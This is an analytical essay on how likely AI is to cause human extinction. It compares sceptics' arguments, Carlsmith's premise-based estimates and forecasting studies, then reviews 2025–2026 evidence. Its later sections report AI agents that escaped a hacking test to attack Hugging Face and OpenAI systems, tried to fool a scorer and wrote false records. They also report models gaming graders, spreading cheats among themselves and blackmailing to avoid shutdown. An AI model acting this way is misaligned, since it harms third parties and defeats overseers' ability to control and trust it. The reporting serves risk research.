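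They may well be right about the causes. But if the precautions were already known, some of the world's richest AI companies failed to use them properly. The risk is close to zero only if companies take such precautions every time, including when a rival is about to overtake them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clearer what their view depends on. In late 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with writers of *AI 2027*, including that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret explosion in AI capabilities. They also agreed that an AI far closer to full human ability than today's would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their view is therefore most reassuring if progress stays gradual, which is least likely if development does not slow down.

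Another optimist, Prakash Narayanan, an AI commentator and former investment banker, expects recursive self-improvement within a year, so his case does not rely on gradual progress. He told Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that the risk of doom by 2050 is "literally zero". He argues that AI is a multiplayer game. Somebody has to pay for every data centre, and he thinks this market will prevent any one AI from taking control of the future.

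Competition might well restrain a single AI, but it gives less protection against many similar systems that go wrong in the same way, which is one of Amodei's worries. Prakash Narayanan's estimate of zero risk also depends on a narrow definition of doom, because he sees a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by 2050.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

A disease that killed 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would leave eight million alive. Extinction requires a catastrophe that also reaches remote islands and people in bunkers, and some sceptics doubt that even a very intelligent system could cause one.

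The research organisation RAND has examined some of the possible routes to extinction. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI broke into those systems. RAND also found that turning AI's advice into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

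Expertise is probably less of an obstacle now. The Straits Times describes a chatbot that gave the biosecurity expert David Relman a vivid explanation of how to make a pathogen resistant to drugs and release it on public transport. The laboratory work is still an obstacle, though an AI could pay or deceive people to do it.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that AI researchers are making claims about other people's fields. He defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. In the usual scenarios, the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and whether either could kill everyone is a question for epidemiologists or weapons experts. He argues that if someone could engineer an extinction-level virus with AI, someone might eventually do it without AI, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should also demand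 much better public health. He adds that an AI trying to dominate humanity would depend on supplies of energy and components that people could sabotage.

This demand for evidence is fair, and predictions of extinction rarely meet it. But timing matters a great deal, because if AI makes such a virus possible 20 years earlier, and cheap enough for far more people to attempt, there is less time to build defences.

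The physical difficulty of killing everyone is a much stronger argument against extinction than against disempowerment, since an AI could disempower humanity by controlling the economy and the armed forces, without finding every last survivor. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* predicts crises rather than the end of civilisation, partly because AI is not yet better than most people at most tasks. Even if that is still true, it describes today's AI, whereas Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the next ten years.

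### Doubts that anyone can know the probability

Marcus's view of the risk differs from LeCun's and Pinker's, though journalists often group him with them because he has spent years pointing out the failures of language models. Talking Points Memo quoted his response to Coxon's resignation post, in which he disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but found the account of dangerous thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic plausible. He also said that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they expect it to begin. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which suggests he did not think the danger was negligible.

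Other critics who regard the numbers as guesswork also don't call the risk low. The Talking Points Memo writer accepts that extinction may be "a very real risk". Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* focuses more on who gets treated as an expert, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how the news coverage constructs expertise.

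None of this implies a low probability. Suppose someone can't decide between 0.01% and 10% and gives each an even chance of being right. Their overall estimate is then about 5%, far closer to Amodei's view than to LeCun's. Marcus could reasonably refuse to weight the figures, but he would still have no grounds for acting as if the lower one were correct.

### Priorities and evidence that could change them

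If the extinction risk without a slowdown is 0.01%, even a perfect slowdown could reduce it by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. A slowdown would also delay any benefits from AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses or helping to deflect an asteroid. On that view, slowing AI could increase the total risk of extinction.

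In 2018 Pinker argued that humanity has a limited budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety, and that this is a reason to ignore AI risk whether or not development slows down. Freitas-Groff (2018) replied in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that this begs the question, because whether AI deserves part of the budget depends on how serious the risk is.

A very low probability of extinction isn't enough to justify spending nothing on preventing it. A 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, more than malaria causes in a year. A sceptic also has to argue that the money would do more good elsewhere or that nobody knows how to reduce the risk. Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor support oversight and security to prevent ordinary harm, and some of that work would also make an AI takeover harder.

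Few of these sceptics have said in advance what would change their minds. The arguments themselves suggest some tests.

| Reason for a low estimate | Does it need AI to stay limited? | What should raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will stop improving well short of human ability | yes | the progress of 2023 to 2026, which has already happened |
| AI has no drive to dominate | no | agents that regularly gather resources or resist shutdown without anyone asking them to |
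| Builders can fix an AI's objectives | no | a system that gets round hard-wired guardrails |
| Knowledge requires slow experiments | partly | rapid AI discoveries in laboratory sciences |
| Adoption is slow and institutions keep control | partly | companies automating AI research before they can supervise it |
| Killing everyone is physically hard | partly | laboratories and factories that AI can run without people |

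Pinker has accepted that AI became more capable than he expected, but he still considers extinction very unlikely. These views are consistent if his estimate rests mainly on AI's lack of ambition and on good engineering, but not if it rests on the limits he described in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, they would have reason to doubt that human supervisors could stay in charge.

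Prakash Narayanan's estimate of exactly zero is the only one that no observation could change. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a probability of zero always stays at zero. When Shapira asked him to imagine an incident far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face, Narayanan said he already expected much crazier things and still ruled out the death of all humans.

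## Which assumptions separate high estimates from low ones

LeCun's estimate of the risk is almost 10,000 times lower than Yudkowsky's, but the numbers don't show which events the two men disagree about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made such disagreements easier to locate by splitting an AI takeover scenario into six premises and giving each a probability. About 30 other people have since assigned their own probabilities to these premises.

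### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about AI agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These agents also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly well what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such agents cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance of the whole sequence:

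0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He never put much weight on the exact numbers. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, asked other researchers to review the report, and he collected their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and the philosopher David Wallace. A group of superforecasters also assessed the premises, and Carlsmith gives their median forecasts from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

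| Premise (assuming those above it) | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Wallace | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: companies can afford to build such agents by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to release | 40% | 75% | 15% | 30% | 58% |
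| Major failure: some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 30% | 75% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 98% | 75% | no answer | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's six figures, multiplied together, give a result more than 100 times Garfinkel's. They differ by a factor of five on alignment, about three on whether a major failure would end in disempowerment, and about two and a half on feasibility, but hardly at all on incentives.

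The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment. Their overall risk estimate is lower because they doubted that misaligned agents would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that the damage would leave humanity disempowered. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, though Carlsmith regards whether it would be as largely a question of ethics. He has moved his estimates only slightly towards theirs, mainly because their written arguments did not persuade him.

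Other reviewers were further apart. Soares gave a total above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, because he thought there was only a 0.1% chance that alignment would be difficult in Carlsmith's sense and a 0.5% chance that a major failure would lead to disempowerment. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the mathematical arguments for instrumental convergence, including one that Soares co-wrote. A flaw in those arguments removes a reason to expect AI to seek power, but it doesn't seem nearly enough to justify an estimate as low as 0.1%.

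All these figures date from 2021 to 2023. Since then, AI's progress and the competition between companies to sell agents have nearly settled the premises about feasibility and incentives. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged doubles Carlsmith's original total to about 10%. Garfinkel's rises from 0.4% to 1.7%, while the superforecasters' figures still multiply to only 0.3%. Wallace's estimate of the chance of disempowerment rises from about 2% to 21%. He might want to change his other figures too, since he suspected that nobody could build such agents without understanding their goals fairly well.

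### Chains of events and alternative routes

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give a very low estimate even when no single step is very unlikely. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the chance of all six is about 53%. At 50% each it is about 1.6%, and at 30% it is about 0.07%. Someone who thinks each step is as likely as not will therefore give an estimate that looks confidently sceptical.

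People are often reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so each premise added to an argument tends to lower the overall estimate. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and both Kokotajlo and Soares raised it in their reviews of Carlsmith's argument. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks that argument, lists as a precondition that some AI systems know whether they are in training or in use. Anyone who gave this precondition an 80% chance and left the other figures unchanged would cut their overall estimate by a fifth.

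People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct chance of all six happening is about 27%, because anyone who saw the first few steps happen should conclude that AI is probably hard to control and expect the remaining steps too.

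The reviews show signs of this problem. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, although group medians need not multiply to the group's overall estimate. Carlsmith accepts that the bias exists, but replies in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. He also regrouped the argument into three premises, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 5% again. This is weak reassurance because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

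Soares objects that the argument is backwards, because it is survival that requires many things to go right. Catastrophe could come from an agent that seemed safe in testing, from one that a company released despite knowing the danger, or from people misusing AI that works as intended. If there were five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

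But alternative routes aren't independent either. A reliable alignment method would close several at once, and if all five routes were open or closed together, the total would still be only 10%. Assuming independence underestimates the probability of a chain of linked events and overestimates the total risk from a set of linked routes.

Carlsmith's total covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI. It is a lower bound even for those, because some could happen even if some of his premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two to allow for them. Lifland, another reviewer, put the probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

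In May 2026 a team from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published an online tree that lets people add up the risk from different routes to catastrophe without counting any route twice. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, describes how the tree works. The first split is between worlds where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and worlds where it does not. The next is whether the danger comes mostly from one AI or from several. If it comes from one, further splits cover whether that AI has any internal model of the catastrophe and whether it expects its actions to cause one. Users give each branch a probability and estimate the chance of catastrophe within it. The website can add the results because only one branch at each level can be true.

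The website can also compare two people by replacing one person's answer with the other's. In one example, a user's overall estimate rises by 2.2 percentage points when they accept that catastrophe is 15% likely, rather than 10%, in a world with several powerful AIs. Accepting the other person's answer can also widen the gap between their totals, because a pessimist who is more hopeful than an optimist about one branch will raise their own total by adopting the optimist's figure for it.

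Building the tree led its makers to consider it significantly more likely that an otherwise aligned AI will cause a catastrophe by mistake, a route they had not thought much about before. The tree is less useful for explaining why LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree. Readers commenting on *We made a map of the doom debate* pointed out that the tree has no branches for the speed of AI progress, for whether present alignment methods will keep working, or for whether governments will act. One commenter thought that a strong treaty and the difficulty of alignment mattered far more than what an AI believes about catastrophe.

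The team wanted a structure that people could accept whatever their views, and as a result the structure seems to leave out most of the questions on which they disagree. The website's ready-made estimates for prominent figures are poor evidence of what those people think, because an AI model generated them from public statements and the people themselves have not endorsed them.

### Whether argument brings people closer

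Some people disagree about the risk because they haven't got far into the arguments, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers says this was true of him. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it.

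He describes the debate as a series of layers, starting with the objections people think of when they first consider the risk, followed by the standard replies and then the replies to those. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now places most of his earlier arguments in the first layer, and a standard reply to the one about wants is MIRI's definition of a goal, which does not require feelings.

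Gowers is too uncertain to recommend a particular view of the risk, but he reasonably asks people who dismiss it because of an initial objection to answer the replies to that objection.

If unfamiliarity explained most of the disagreement, the gap should shrink once both sides had studied each other's arguments. The 2022 tournament was a poor test of this. One participant later said there was barely any arguing, at least in their subgroup. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

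The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would become clear by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

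The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered theirs said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That reason for a lower estimate would not hold if the attention neither slowed development nor led to another effective response.

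One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would discover, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A discovery would worry the sceptics more, and several years without one would reassure the other side. But for the median pair of participants, knowing the answer was expected to reduce the gap between their estimates only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

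A larger effect was unlikely because the two sides cared about different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes mostly concerned alignment research. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help to produce lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways, and they found theoretical arguments with many steps unconvincing. AI's near-term effect on the economy, though often debated, was not a strong crux for either group. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Learning from peers in this way is sensible if they have found new evidence, but it could also keep a whole group wrong for a long time.

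The groups were much closer about the long term. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction and other bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the human population or making people very unhappy. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one such outcome, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Both groups also thought AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. However, the worried group expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

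The sceptics therefore still took the risks from AI seriously. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Each group had only 11 people, and one was chosen through a network that was already worried about AI, so we can't infer from the medians what experts in general think. The collaboration is better evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments and still give estimates more than 100 times apart.

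### The cruxes if nobody slows down

The 405-year gap between the groups' dates shows most clearly how much the speed of progress matters. Carlsmith's premises give it little weight because he deliberately emphasised recursive self-improvement and very rapid progress less than other writers did. Speed determines how much time people have between the first serious failures and AI that can take over. If companies need two years to understand and repair a serious failure, they get two attempts in a five-year transition and none in a six-month one. Without a slowdown, nobody can deliberately lengthen the transition. Christiano worries that it could last only months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change over decades. These views lead to very different estimates even among people who agree about how difficult alignment is.

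Alignment difficulty also depends on how much money or performance companies will give up to make a system safe, which Carlsmith calls the "alignment tax". He estimated how likely it is that safe agents would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, which is a different question from whether alignment is possible. Racing companies may not adopt a method that sacrifices much money or performance, so an optimist about a world without a slowdown has to believe that good methods will sacrifice little, or that governments will make companies use the ones that sacrifice more.

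The superforecasters and Kokotajlo disagreed most about whether misaligned AI could take over. Given a major failure, the superforecasters put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5%, while Kokotajlo put it at 95%. Sceptics of a takeover expect other AI systems, better cybersecurity and control of computing power to help people regain control. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted more attention to human advantages besides intelligence, but also to the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily.

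Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it is doing and resisting attempts to shut it down. The judgement is good evidence about the systems assessed, but a forecaster who expects development to continue at full speed also has to predict how long it will remain true and whether defences will improve as quickly as AI does.

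The absence of a slowdown most directly affects assumptions about how society would respond. Carlsmith thought major failures were less likely because he expected plenty of warnings first, and some of the reviewers were more hopeful than he was. One anonymous software engineer gave only a 10% chance of a major failure, largely for this reason. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even with warnings, and thought few systems would be capable enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop afterwards. *My p(doom) is 17.42%*, a personal estimate, is more optimistic and reports increased confidence that people could identify a misaligned system and stop it. But it accepts that a sudden jump from harmless to lethal AI would leave no time to deal with risks as they appeared.

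Ruling out a slowdown removes one of the strongest responses to a warning, though companies could still withdraw a dangerous system and governments could still impose security rules. As an invented example, suppose this raises Carlsmith's chance of a major failure from 65% to 80%, and his chance that such a failure leads to disempowerment from 40% to 50%. With feasibility and incentives both set at 100%, these changes raise his total from 10% to about 15%. People who expect governments to react strongly to warnings should raise their estimates more than people who, like Soares, never expected much from governments.

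People who agree on everything up to this point may still give different figures for extinction, because they disagree about whether AI would kill everyone after taking over. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's results, considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The institute's definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 20% and thinks a fifth of takeovers would kill everyone should put the chance of extinction at 4%, which looks much more optimistic than 20% even though both figures come from the same beliefs.

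## What the behaviour of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 shows

Much of the gap between high and low estimates of the risk without a slowdown comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to align. People used to argue about both questions mainly from theory and analogy. Researchers now have some relevant measurements, but all of them come from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and many were made by the companies that build those systems.

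### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI progress is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement.

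In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

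The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research progress. Infobae reported that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research did not become 45 times faster. A commenter on an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR explains why code output can grow faster than research. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could run only twice as many experiments. Any further growth in code would have to come from code that adds little, or from research that needs less of the other work than before. Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks, a figure that thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes in a list of criticisms of the company.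 This estimate is hard to interpret too, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in AI capability, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model's documentation says that it did not reach DeepMind's alert thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. Yet in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor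 in the lab's recent gains.

These statements may not contradict each other. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing much of the research while the overall rate of progress stays the same. Kavukcuoglu might also have been promoting the company, and the October report might have been cautious because governments were paying attention. DeepMind measured itself, so its report is weaker evidence than an outside assessment, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration extends to the whole industry.

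METR's estimate fits the view that recursive self-improvement has begun, but it can't show how far the process will go. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research after 12 months and doubles it again after another six, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings would then happen within 24 months. If a shortage of computing power or slow experiments hold research back, the speed might double once and stay there, so that ten years of progress would take five. Someone who had measured only the first doubling couldn't tell which case they were in.

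Even the milder case would halve the time that safety teams have to study each generation of models, unless AI speeds up their work too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most data on such automation are capability benchmarks, which may not show whether it helps capabilities research more than safety research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, mainly an internal research model that it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a piece of software with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. It ran the agents with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products.

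An estimated 30–40% of the programs were impossible to break into through the permitted flaw. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in a software library they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task.

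They did not stop there, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool it. On 10 July one of them found login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find clues about the scorer there. About 700 of them joined the attack, running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taking a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the text was obtained, so the agents had no need to fool it.

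From 13 July the agents also went further into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert led OpenAI to them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI could have acted much earlier, because one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

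The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of what they were pursuing. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and over 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. Some stopped working on their own tasks and instead gained access and collected credentials and information for the group. Others joined experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would teach the group about the scorer.

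This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody had asked the agents to take control of other companies' computers, and they did so because it seemed useful for getting a passing score. Any low estimate of extinction risk that depends on AI having no tendency to gather resources should therefore be higher. But the evidence does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they had any plan beyond the test.

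The agents were not mainly trying to deceive people either. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, and at least 96 contained false records of what an agent had done, but the ones the researchers found were small, obvious trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, the same technique could hide misbehaviour from a human reader, and more careful uses of it would have been harder to find.

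The investigation had important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There was so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents involved were running on that model. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

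OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing goals it learned from being rewarded for success at tasks. Sceptics who blame bad engineering are partly right, since a test environment with no route to the internet would have contained the agents, but poor containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. According to thezvi, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the break-ins by its own agents, but later retreated from that letter.

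### Models that work for the grader

Training that rewards a model for high scores may teach it to pursue the score more than the task. This is difficult to detect because such a model behaves just like one that shares its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

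Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

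| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar when the task tempted it to falsify a regulatory report. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users or leadership. Its choices changed much less when users and leadership disagreed with each other.

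The rise was weak or uncertain on some of these tests, and a model that had gone through safety training might have behaved better. The rise is still good evidence for one of MIRI's central claims, that a model can do well in training for reasons its developers did not intend. It also suggests that the problem could be hard to correct, because penalising a dishonest answer may only teach such a model that this grader marks down dishonesty.

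The experiment also gives some support to people who think alignment is tractable. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed, observed how it behaved, and found a preference that ordinary scores would not have shown. When they tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or company leaders, it usually identified which of these the model had been trained to please.

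### Cheating that spreads

The Hugging Face agents also influenced one another, which tests of a single model would miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. They could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

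In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record still went on to cheat.

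The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Other results were more encouraging. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats in the networks from 30% to 12%, and when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, so capable models in a team do not inevitably copy each other's cheats. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of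 models may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass, which probably made cheating more tempting than usual. The results are still relevant to the hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check. Some agents restrained others by warning them, but seeing a cheat that the system had accepted influenced agents more than a warning did, and 82% of agents that saw both cheated.

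### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Misbehaviour matters less if developers can reliably train it away. Anthropic's researchers tried this after finding that Claude and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

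The researchers got better results from a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave good advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself faced the dilemma and could act on its decision. The method matched the best result from direct training with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, training on invented documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

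This is some of the best evidence against the view that alignment training only teaches a model to pass a particular test. The researchers also found a model that did fail in this way. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never misbehaved on that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in less familiar situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

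Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. They also say aligning superintelligence remains unsolved. Anthropic later found other failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

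Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the good results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. It is hard for developers to know in advance which kind they have. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different descriptions of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Developers might use this to make training more reliable, but it also means they can't predict what a model will learn just by looking at the alignment examples.

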